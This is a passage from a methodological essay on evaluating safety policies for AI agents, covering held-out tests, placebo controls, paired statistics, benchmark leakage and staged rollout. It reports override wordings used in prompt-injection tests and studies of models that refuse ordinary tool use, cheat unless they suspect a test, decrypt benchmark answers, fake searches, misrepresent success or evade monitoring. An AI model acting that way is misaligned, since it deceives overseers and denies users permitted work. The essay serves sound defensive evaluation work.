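This makes 840 attacked cases and 140 clean ones. The evaluator runs all 980 cases once with the policy and once without it, for a total of 1,960 runs. The test should also use new attacker goals, as in the four-cell design described earlier.

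The designers can simulate the far test without using its data. They build the policy on four of the five current domains, try it on the fifth, and repeat this with a different domain left out each time. They can do the same with the four known attack families. If a policy built without the calendar domain fails there, it will probably fail in payroll too, and the designers still have time to change the policy.

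Suppose the unguarded agent completes 40 of the 50 clean near tasks (80%) and 63 of the 90 clean far tasks (70%). With the policy, it completes 39 (78%) and 45 (50%). The guarded agent scores 28 points lower on the far tasks than on the near ones, but part of that drop comes from the far tasks being harder for any agent. The policy itself lowers the completion rate by 2 points in the current domains and 20 points in the planned ones. The company can use the policy today but should revise it before adding payroll.

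The company should report each cell separately. More than 60% of the attacked cases are in the far test, so an average over all 840 would mostly describe domains that the assistant doesn't yet work in. The large number of cases can also give false confidence, because they come from only 140 tasks, three new domains and two withheld attack families. Running more tasks would measure performance against those two families more precisely, but not against any other family.

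Mou and colleagues paid about $0.05 in model fees for each attacked case, so generating 840 would cost about $45. Most of the effort would go into checking them, which would take a reviewer 70 hours at five minutes per case.

### Four common faults

A team can follow all nine steps and still produce a misleading test. The table pairs four common faults with a check for each.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
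| The training and test tasks share templates | Add tasks from a source that the designers did not write |
| The same model wrote the tasks and helped build the policy | Have people or an unrelated model write part of the test, and compare the scores |
| The judge from training also scores the test | Score with code or a different judge, and have people review a sample |
| The undefended agent already resists the attacks | Run the undefended agent first and publish its attack success rate for each family |

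A test can miss a failure when its tasks look new but share templates with the training tasks. Before its second round of training, Tu and Tu's chosen model behaved safely in all 1,020 runs on task families excluded from training, compared with 689 for the untrained model. Those tasks still used the same sandbox, tools and style of checking as the training tasks, so the test missed the model's failure to improve on ToolPrivBench with the default prompt.

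Kovalenko and Redchych found a similar problem in their first trained version, which did better than the untrained model in both the office and the shop. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an outside test of tool use, its accuracy on one group of prompts fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling the tool it needed, often saying that it had no access to that tool. The cause was about 780 examples of stock refusals in the public training data. The researchers' own tests missed the problem because every task either clearly needed a tool or clearly did not. Even tests in a new domain can miss a fault if the same people wrote the tasks with the same generator.

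The second fault arises when one model's mistakes enter both the policy and the test. In PolicyGym, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the calls and supplied labels for both training and testing. If it misread a rule about time zones, the guard could learn the misreading and be scored as correct on the test. Shang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared biases, and their code checks and human review reduce it. A guard they trained on labels from code alone missed 11.4% of violations on the near test and 11.2% on the far test. Both rates are well below the untrained guard's, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on Claude's labels.

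An agent may also learn what the judge used in its training overlooks. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used one language model during training to judge whether an agent had stayed safe and whether it had finished the legitimate part of its task. A high score from that model afterwards might simply mean that the agent had learned to satisfy it. The paper's results on AgentDojo are more informative because AgentDojo checks outcomes with code. On that benchmark, attack success fell from 22.2% to 6.2%, and utility under attack rose from 53.6% to 66.5%.

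An undefended agent's resistance to an attack can depend on the attack's wording. In ToolHazard's tests on GPT-5, an old wording that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions succeeded 1.2% of the time, while one that supplies a ready-made tool call succeeded 59.1%. A designer who tested a policy only against the first wording could report a near-zero attack success rate even if the policy did nothing.

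Keeping only the cases in which the undefended agent failed can make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose every attack succeeds half the time, at random. The evaluator runs 200 attacks without a policy, keeps the 100 that succeed, and reruns those with a policy that does nothing. About 50 will succeed, so the policy will seem to have halved attack success. It is safer to choose whole attack families by their results on development tasks, and then run the undefended agent again on every test case.

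## Crediting the policy: comparisons, placebo policies and sample size

Suppose a company adds two pages of safety rules to its agent's prompt, and fewer attacks then succeed on held-out tasks. Something other than the rules may have caused the improvement. Any two extra pages might have changed the agent's behaviour. The agent may have spent more tokens checking its work, or become more cautious about everything. If a language model scores the runs, it may give higher scores to answers that mention safety. To rule out one of these causes, an evaluator needs a version of the agent that has the cause but not the rules.

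### What to compare the policy with

| Comparison | What the agent gets | What it means if the agent does as well as with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Nothing extra | The policy has no visible effect on these tasks |
| One plain sentence | The most important rule, in a few words | The other rules add nothing here |
| Placebo policy | Text of the same length and format, and as many extra model calls, without the rules' content | Length, format or general caution produced the gain |
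| Equal computation | No rules, but as many tokens, steps or attempts as the policy uses | Extra computation produced the gain |

An operator may not care why a policy works. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable instructions for agents, partly supports this attitude. Comparing the policy with no policy, as in the net-benefit formula, is the right way to decide whether to switch it on, because the extra computation is part of what the operator installs. A comparison at equal computation tests whether the same computation would do more good elsewhere. In one study that Zhang discusses, the advantage of several add-ons over a plain web agent often disappeared when researchers allowed the plain agent 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed the page descriptions it read.

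The cause of an improvement matters once the operator wants to change the policy. If one sentence of a two-page policy works as well as the whole, the operator can delete the rest, along with any over-blocking it causes. If a placebo policy works as well as the real one, rewriting the rules to cover a new threat will probably achieve nothing.

Placebos can have effects of their own. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model answered questions after reading several candidate solutions in a prompt of about 18,700 tokens. The placebo prompt instead contained solutions of about the same length to unrelated problems. Accuracy with the placebo was 16.4 points lower than with no solutions. Accuracy with relevant solutions was only 4.5 points higher than with the placebo, a difference that could be chance. Without the placebo, a reader might have blamed the content of the relevant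 solutions for the drop in accuracy. But prompt length may not fully explain the drop either, because 104 of the 192 wrong answers with the placebo matched an answer in one of the unrelated solutions. A placebo policy should therefore contain nothing that the agent could copy or act on by mistake.

A placebo can also help show whether a policy's content made the difference. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) tested "skills", instruction files that an agent reads when a task calls for them. One helpful skill explained a company's conventions for its access logs, and its placebo was about as long but left them out. The helpful skill passed their test on both models they tried, and the placebo failed. In a later experiment with published skills, however, a placebo raised the pass rate by itself and passed the test too, because the test compared each skill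 with no skill. Comparing a policy directly with its placebo is safer.

A permission gate adds no text to the prompt, so it needs a different kind of placebo. One option is a gate that blocks the same share of tool calls at random, since any gate that blocks enough calls will stop some attacks.

All versions should start from the same states and run at about the same time. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated testing a useless skill against results without it that were collected before the provider improved the model. Every decision rule they tried accepted the skill in at least 65% of cases. The choice of statistical test mattered much less than running both versions together.

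### A long procedure on healthcare tasks

*When Agent Governance Helps* includes two of these comparisons. Johnson and Naimi wrote a procedure of about 5,200 characters that sets out a working cycle and nine kinds of decision that the agent must leave to people. They placed it before each of the 75 tasks in CHI-Bench, which cover prior authorization (a clinic asks an insurer to approve treatment in advance), utilization management (the insurer reviews such requests) and care management. The agent works with 87 tools in 20 simulated healthcare apps. A rubric scores the final state from 0 to 1, and the agent passes only if it meets every required check. The experiment measured performance on ordinary work, not resistance to attacks.

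The table shows the results for Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 20 tasks from the first two areas.

| Version | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 0.431 | 2 |
| One sentence telling the agent to re-read every write and confirm that it was saved | 0.590 | 4 |
| Procedure cut to about 1,200 characters | 0.478 | 2 |
| Full procedure | 0.393 | 1 |

Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure competes with the task for a small model's limited capacity. The short version's better score fits this explanation, but that version also has fewer instructions. A placebo of 5,200 characters would help separate the effect of length from that of the instructions.

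Twenty tasks are too few to show much about whether the procedure helps or harms. The increase from two passes to four is the weakest evidence. Even if two tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed back, chance alone would move both in the same direction half the time. A sign test in the study gave a p-value of about 0.75. The harm from the full procedure is just as doubtful. On one prior-authorization task, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.10, which lowers an average over 20 tasks by 0.045. The average fell by only 0.038 in total, so without that task the procedure would have come out slightly ahead. On a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average over 73 tasks was 0.330 without the procedure and 0.333 with it.

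The frontier models had more varied results, with up to 25 tasks in each area.

| Model | Prior authorization: tasks passed (of 25) | Utilization management: change in score | Care management: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 → 10 | +0.085 | +0.018 (6 tasks) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 → 8 | −0.248 | no result |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 3 → 8 | −0.021 | −0.188 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 7 → 7 | +0.006 | +0.007 |

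For Opus 4.8, success on prior authorization rose from 24% to 40%. For both Gemini and Kimi, five tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed back. If chance alone decided the direction of each change, all five would be favourable once in 32 times. One such result would be unremarkable in a study with about a dozen comparisons, but improvement by three models in the same area is better evidence. The same procedure had no effect on GPT-5.6-sol there, and it made Gemini much worse on utilization management.

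The benefit therefore depends on the combination of policy, model and task set, so a claim that "the procedure helps" is incomplete without all three. An operator who changes the agent's model should repeat the comparison.

A later part of the study shows why the agents being compared need equal computation. The researchers added general advice on decisions and, for each case, a checklist of what complete work must contain, written without the answer key. With one attempt at each task, Opus 4.8 passed 17 of the 25 prior-authorization tasks with these additions and 6 with no policy. It passed 21 with the additions when it made five attempts at each task and one was selected. Comparing 21 with 6 would credit the policy with four tasks that the agent gained from extra attempts.

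The researchers also removed the case-specific facts and kept only the general advice, which produced 12 passes. Including the facts turned seven failures into passes and two passes into failures, a difference that chance could easily produce (two-sided p = 0.18). The researchers froze the policy before this run and called it held-out, but they had refined the facts on the same 25 tasks, which are therefore training tasks by the standard used here.

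### A learned rule and its shuffled copy

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) made fuller use of placebos. In its system, a gate in code blocks forbidden actions, and the agent writes itself a one-sentence rule based on what was blocked. Because the gate works regardless of the rule, the rule can only affect how often the agent proposes forbidden actions. The test used forbidden actions whose names the agent had never seen, mostly in scenarios where a robot chooses what to do.

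The researchers compared the learned rule with two controls. One, the shuffled control, used the same refusals but attached the reasons to the wrong actions. The other was a rule learned from a different kind of forbidden action. The table gives the share of proposals that were forbidden.

| Model | No rule | Learned rule | Shuffled control | Rule from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.9% | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |
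| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9% | 26.4% | 21.8% | 28.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.4% | 42.9% | 27.9% | 42.9% |

The learned rule did better than no rule on all three models, but the shuffled control did equally well on Mistral and better on the other two. Qin and colleagues had predicted that the learned rule would beat both controls, and they report that it didn't. They conclude that the agents had learned to avoid the kinds of action the gate had refused, and had also become somewhat more cautious in general.

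The shuffled control isn't a pure placebo, because it still contains the list of refused actions. The rule from another domain is closer to a placebo, and it produced 58% of the learned rule's reduction on Mistral, 87% on Qwen and all of it on Phi. The rules read like general advice. For example, Qwen's rule was to avoid actions that could cause harm or violate safety protocols without proper authorization.

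A second test checked for caution directly by adding permitted actions that resemble forbidden ones, such as reading a public configuration file instead of a secret one. On Mistral, the learned rule cut forbidden proposals from 86% to 11%, but the agent also needlessly avoided 26% of the permitted actions. With a plain reminder to be careful, it avoided none. On the other two small models, results with the learned rule and the reminder were statistically indistinguishable.

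Two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed no forbidden actions and avoided no permitted ones, with or without a rule. In the companion essay *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) say that refusals transferred as "diffuse caution" from small models up to frontier systems. That goes too far, because the frontier models made no errors without a rule that a rule could have corrected.

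Some results suggest that specific content helps. Qwen proposed forbidden actions 5.4% of the time when told which action the gate had refused, compared with 22.9% when told only that a refusal had happened (p = 0.068 across 14 tasks). In a version with software tasks, the learned rule reduced Mistral's rate from 14% to zero, while the shuffled control left it at 14%. That difference may come from only one or two tasks. An evaluator who ran only the robot scenarios would have reached the opposite conclusion about the shuffled control from one who ran only the software tasks.

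### Friendly judges and renamed tools

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) held out the judge as well as the tasks, so that a model could not score well just by learning what its training judge rated highly. The experiment trained four small open models on 72 of the 144 simulated-tool tasks in ToolEmu and tested them on the other 72. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When a model was trained on one judge's ratings, the other judge scored the final model.

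Safety training still produced large safety gains under the unfamiliar judge, so the models had learned more than the training judge's quirks. But helpfulness generally fell as safety rose. Across all the training methods, changes in the two scores lay close to a downward line (R² = 0.77), and training on both goals at once only moved the models along it. A flat refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so a high safety score can reflect either good judgement or mere caution, even with a held-out judge. The training data included better strategies, such as looking up missing information before acting, but the models didn't adopt them.

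A held-out judge gives only partial protection, because both judges worked from the same instructions and may share blind spots. Publishing the training judge's scores would also be useful, since the gap between the two judges' scores would suggest how much of the gain is specific to one judge.

Even a tool's name and description can change a score. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary AgentDojo tool a threatening name and description without changing what it did. Attack success against GPT-4o-mini changed by only half a point, but benign utility fell 5.36 points on tasks that needed the tool. The agent wasn't avoiding the tool, since it still called it in 99.6% of runs.

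However, the new name may not have caused the fall. On tasks that didn't use the tool, benign utility rose by 5.24 points, although nothing those tasks depend on had changed. The researchers suspect something like a change in the provider's model during the experiment and call the result suggestive. Either way, a five-point shift unrelated to protection would hide the small losses that a test of a safety policy is supposed to detect.

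Tool names had a clearer effect on another benchmark, MCPTox. Threatening names lowered attack success against GPT-5-mini by 11.0 points. Harmless placebo names with the same length and capitalisation lowered it by 8.5 points, so most of the effect didn't require threatening words. Without the placebo, the researchers would probably have credited the threatening words with the whole effect.

Some safety policies wrap each tool and rename it. The right placebo for such a policy is the same wrapper with its checks switched off.

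### Paired runs, with the task as the unit

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because easy and hard tasks affect both versions alike. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks without a policy and 67 with it, having lost four tasks and gained one. With *b* tasks lost, *c* gained and *n* in total, the change is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, or −3 points. Its standard error is

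√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(5 − 0.09) / 100 ≈ 2.2 points

If the evaluator had used a separate set of 100 tasks for each version, the standard error would have been about 6.6 points. Matching the paired design's precision would have taken nearly nine times as many tasks.

Repeated runs of one task don't count as extra tasks. Qin and colleagues ran seven held-out tasks five times each. For Mistral's learned rule, treating the 35 pairs of runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.0006. The correct value, with the task as the unit, is 0.25. Three tasks improved and none got worse, so the test gives 2 × (1/2)³. An evaluator should average each task's runs first and then compare the averages.

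A lost task also doesn't prove that the policy caused the loss. Zhang gives the example of two identical agents that each succeed half the time. If each runs once per task, the first will succeed and the second will fail on 25% of tasks. If each runs three times per task, the second will have the lower average on about 34% of tasks, and adding more tasks won't reduce that share. Running the unguarded agent twice shows how many changes to expect from chance. Karamchandani and colleagues got such a check when two of their MCPTox versions turned out to be identical. GPT-5-mini's attack success rates under the two versions still differed by about two points.

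### What zero successful attacks can show

If each attack succeeds with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that 64 attacks all fail is (1 − *a*)^64. The largest rate that still gives zero successes at least 5% of the time is

*a* = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%

This is why the pattern guard in the CT0 experiment, which stopped all 64 attacks, may still let through nearly one in twenty. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the policy would have to stop 299 out of 299 attacks.

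This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, which is rarely true in benchmarks. The 64 attacks on the pattern guard combined each of 32 tasks with the same two wordings. If both attacks on a task tend to succeed or fail together, the experiment is closer to 32 independent trials, and the limit rises to 8.9%. For a claim about untested wordings, the sample size is two, and the limit is 78%.

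### Showing that a policy costs little

To show that a policy's loss of utility is acceptable, the evaluator sets a limit in advance, such as 3 points, and tests whether the data rule out a loss that large. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Chettupalli and Dingari use a standard sample-size formula for paired tests, which for this case becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

where *m* is the limit and *d* is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction. The number 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% risk of approving a policy that loses the full 3 points. The number 0.842 gives an 80% chance of approving a policy that has no overall effect on utility. If 10% of tasks change outcome,

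*n* = 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 690 paired tasks

If 20% change, the number doubles to about 1,370. If the policy's true loss is 1 point, it is only 2 points below the limit, and the evaluator needs about 1,540 tasks.

Under the same assumptions, AgentDojo's 97 user tasks are enough only for a limit of about 8 points, and the 32 tasks in the CT0 experiment only for about 14. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a loss of 3 points can outweigh a large cut in rare attacks. If 1% of cases are attacked, a policy that loses 3 points and stops the attack from succeeding in 20% of attacked cases breaks even only when a successful attack does about 15 times as much harm as a lost task. This figure leaves out the policy's effect on attacked tasks and its running costs.

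Repeating runs can reduce the number of tasks needed. If outcomes change only because of randomness between runs, running each version twice per task and averaging the results halves the variance, so about 345 tasks are enough. If the policy reliably breaks some tasks and fixes others, repeats help much less, and the evaluator has to write more tasks.

### Two tests for one policy, or one test for many

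An evaluator who requires a policy to pass both an attack test and a utility test doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. A policy that loses too much work can be approved only if it wrongly passes the utility test, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the attack test's result. The same argument applies to a policy that doesn't stop enough attacks.

Requiring a policy to pass both tests makes good policies fail more often. If a good policy has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the chance for each test to 90% raises the chance of passing both to 81%, but the utility test then needs about 950 tasks instead of 690.

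Testing several policies and keeping whichever passes raises the chance of a mistake. If ten policies all lose exactly 3 points and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the utility test, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. That policy may just be lucky, as with the best of twenty equal rule sets. One remedy is to test each policy at the 0.5% level (5% divided by ten), which needs about 1,300 tasks. Another, which needs fewer tasks, is to choose a single policy on the development set and test only that one.

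Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good causes the same problem. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, useless skills passed 20% to 35% of the time when an ordinary test was repeated after every new task. In their alternative, the evaluator starts with a total of 1 and repeatedly bets that the policy helps. In a simple version with a fixed stake, each task gained multiplies the total by 1.25, each task lost multiplies it by 0.75, and unchanged tasks have no effect. If the policy is useless, the total isn't expected to grow, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after each task and approve the policy as soon as the total reaches 20, which takes at least 14 gains. With stakes that adapt to the data, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain used 148 tasks on average, compared with 137 for an ordinary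 test of fixed size.

Betting doesn't protect against a designer who keeps submitting new versions. In the simulations, a useless skill passed within five attempts 12.7% of the time and within twenty attempts 42.4% of the time, even though every attempt was tested on fresh tasks. Dividing the permitted error among the versions, so that each new one has to pass a stricter test, reduced the rate over twenty attempts to 2.4%.

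## Whether a held-out result carries over to deployment

A company that has measured a policy's net benefit on held-out tasks still has to infer how the policy will do with its own users. The inference needs four premises:

1. The test tasks resemble what users ask for.
2. The test attacks resemble what real attackers try, and the evaluator has allowed for how often they try it.
3. The agent behaves in the test as it would outside.
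4. None of this changes soon.

### Tasks taken from real use

The most direct way to satisfy the first premise is to take the tasks from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer, unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers measured how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occurred in real traffic and compared those rates with the simulated ones.

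Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The worst forecast was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic requests are therefore not enough if the test's tools behave differently from the real ones.

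Two careful copies of one test can also give different results. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea each used their own software to run the same three agents on the same 12 office and personal tasks. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best agent made no mistakes in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's version and 21 of 60 in Korea's. Neither study compared an agent's scores with and without a safety policy. The difference between those scores may carry over to deployment better than the scores do, because some errors affect both equally and cancel out.

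### How a public test leaks

A public test becomes less reliable over time. People discuss its tasks and answers in papers, blog posts and code repositories, and developers then train new models on those pages. Designers also learn which attacks a popular benchmark contains and build their policies around them.

OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons for dropping a test it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from public repositories, and hidden tests check each solution. The first reason was that models had already been exposed to some of the problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged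 almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

The second reason was faulty scoring. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

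A safety policy can look worse or better than it is if a model has already trained on the test attacks. If the agent's model has trained on them, it resists them without the policy, so a good policy seems to add nothing. If a guard model has trained on them, a poor policy looks good. Running the agent without the policy reveals the first problem but not the second.

Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

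OpenAI recommends putting passwords on published test files and filtering out training data that contains canary strings, unique markers that identify a file as test material. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation. The alternatives in the table need less cooperation but are less open.

| Kind of test | How it limits leakage | What it costs in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Only the evaluator sees the tasks | Outsiders can't rerun the test or find faulty tasks |
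| Rotating | The evaluator publishes each set only after replacing it | Outsiders can check a result only later, and scores from different sets aren't directly comparable |
| Newly generated | A program writes fresh tasks for each test | Outsiders can inspect the program, but nobody may have reviewed the tasks it wrote |

A private test suits a company deciding about its own agent. For a benchmark that many groups share, rotating the test sets is probably the best compromise, provided the evaluator reruns a few old policies on each new set to link the scores. Privacy also limits who can run realistic tests, but outsiders can still learn something useful from public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

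### Real attackers and real attack rates

A classifier's miss rate can differ greatly between synthetic and real dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the auto mode classifier, a permission gate, missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Agents had also attempted 52 dangerous actions in employees' real sessions, usually by going further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of these. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, an operator with only the synthetic set would have expected a miss rate about a third of the one measured on the real actions.

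Anthropic later had outside testers attack the gate. Apollo Research, a safety company, shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't miss rates on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running with the gate, and none succeeded. Without the gate, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the result is due almost entirely to the models themselves. The testers had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so the result is weak evidence about attacks tuned on the current models.

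The evaluator also has to reweight the results to match the real share of dangerous actions, as in the PolicyGym example, and this can reverse the choice between policies. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, a fast filter checks each action, and slower reasoning then reviews the ones it flags. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real dangerous actions. The two stages together block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of real dangerous ones. The next table shows how much worse a missed dangerous action must be than a wrongly blocked harmless one for the filter alone to be the better choice.

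| Share of actions that are dangerous | Break-even harm of a missed action |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 wrongly blocked actions |
| 1% | 77 |
| 0.01% | 7,800 |

On a test set that is half dangerous actions, the filter alone looks better even if a miss and a false alarm count equally. If only 0.01% of actions are dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. Both stages together would block 83 of those and about 4,000 harmless actions, while the filter alone would block 93 and about 85,000. Anthropic says that the agent usually needs one retry after a wrongly blocked action, so 4,000 wrong blocks may be tolerable.

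Developers can measure false alarms directly on real traffic, and attack tests can't replace that measurement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons of mass destruction. People spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break one version, but that version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For four later systems, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports both the refusal rate on production traffic in the first week and the number of serious weaknesses that testers found per thousand queries. This format is good for agents too, because it combines data from ordinary users with data from determined attackers.

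The share of dangerous actions in deployment is harder to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. An operator could use such counts to weight tests of an agent's own misbehaviour, but they don't show how often outsiders try to hijack an agent, which also depends on what the agent can access.

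### Agents that notice the test

In the Singapore and Korea study, reviewers read a tenth of the runs and then searched others for the odd behaviour they had found. Agents rarely said that they were in a simulation, and only while booking flights on a website. After a card error, one agent concluded that the site was a demo and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it invented reservation details and added the flights to the user's calendar. An earlier exercise by nine governments and institutions, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, recommended realistic tasks and tools partly because they might make agents less likely to notice a simulation, but it didn't measure this effect.

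Agents can often recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of ordinary tests as tests, including private ones, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, gave the tests away. The copy labelled only 5.1% of replayed real conversations as tests, which is a strong argument for building tests from real sessions.

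Recent models also seem to act more often on suspicions that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its models' internal states. Awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the choices became safer or by how much. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

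Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect on its success rate, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

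An informal experiment by peralice (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong as *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits this pattern. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The line mentions behaviour as well as the test, so it may have worked by hinting at the test's purpose. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

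A safety policy could give the same kind of hint. An agent that reads two pages of rules about hidden instructions and then finds an artificial-looking inbox may conclude that somebody is testing it for prompt injection. If the rules' only effect were the same as that of peralice's line, an evaluator would credit them with a 27-point improvement. With a real inbox, the agent would have less reason to suspect a test, and much of the improvement could disappear.

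A held-out test can also understate a policy's benefit. If the agent suspects a test even without the policy, it cheats in only 7% of runs before the policy has any effect. A policy that halves cheating then seems to prevent 3.5 percentage points of it, instead of the 17 it would prevent if the agent suspected nothing. Evaluators can check for both errors by having a detector classify runs with and without the policy as tests or real use. If it labels runs with the policy as tests more often, the policy may be helping the agent recognize the test. A permission check in code makes the same decision about a given action whatever the agent suspects, but the agent's suspicions still affect which actions it proposes.

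### Releasing a policy in stages

The fourth premise is usually false, because developers replace models, add tools and edit rules. Lv and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of tools until they performed almost perfectly. Performance then fell to varying degrees when the researchers changed the wording of requests, the format of tool results or the rules a tool used to calculate its answer. Misbehaviour rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

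*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts who concluded that benchmarks can't replace pilots and continued monitoring. A staged release is one way to do both.

1. Run the new policy silently. It records what it would have blocked, while the existing protections stay on. Reviewers check a sample of those actions and a sample of the ones it would have allowed.
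2. Enforce the policy in a random share of sessions and compare completed work, approvals, delays and complaints with the other sessions.
3. Extend it to everyone if the losses are acceptable.
4. Repeat the held-out tests, with and without the policy, whenever the model, tools or rules change.

The silent stage measures false alarms on real work with almost no disruption to users. It can't show what an agent would do after a block, so the second stage is necessary.

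Random assignment matters because users who choose a policy differ from those who don't. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gate may have caused the difference, but people who kept manual approval may also have given their agents riskier work. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for some subscription plans before others. That limits the damage from a bad policy, but a comparison between plans wouldn't isolate the policy's effect either, because users on different plans also differ.

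A randomized trial can measure lost work fairly precisely. If agents complete 80% of tasks, about 20,000 sessions in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point in the completion rate.

Serious attacks are too rare to study by comparing live sessions with and without the policy. Suppose that one session in 100,000 ends in a successful hijacking without the policy, and the policy halves that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 3.7 million sessions in each group, and about 37 users in the unprotected group would be hijacked. An operator can't reasonably withhold a protection that it expects to work just to measure its effect. The evidence on serious attacks has to come from held-out tests, including attacks on test accounts that contain no real data. Limits on irreversible actions should apply from the first day, without a silent stage.

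Real failures can still improve the tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and wrote new adversarial tests based on them. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

### Proofs and fixed permissions

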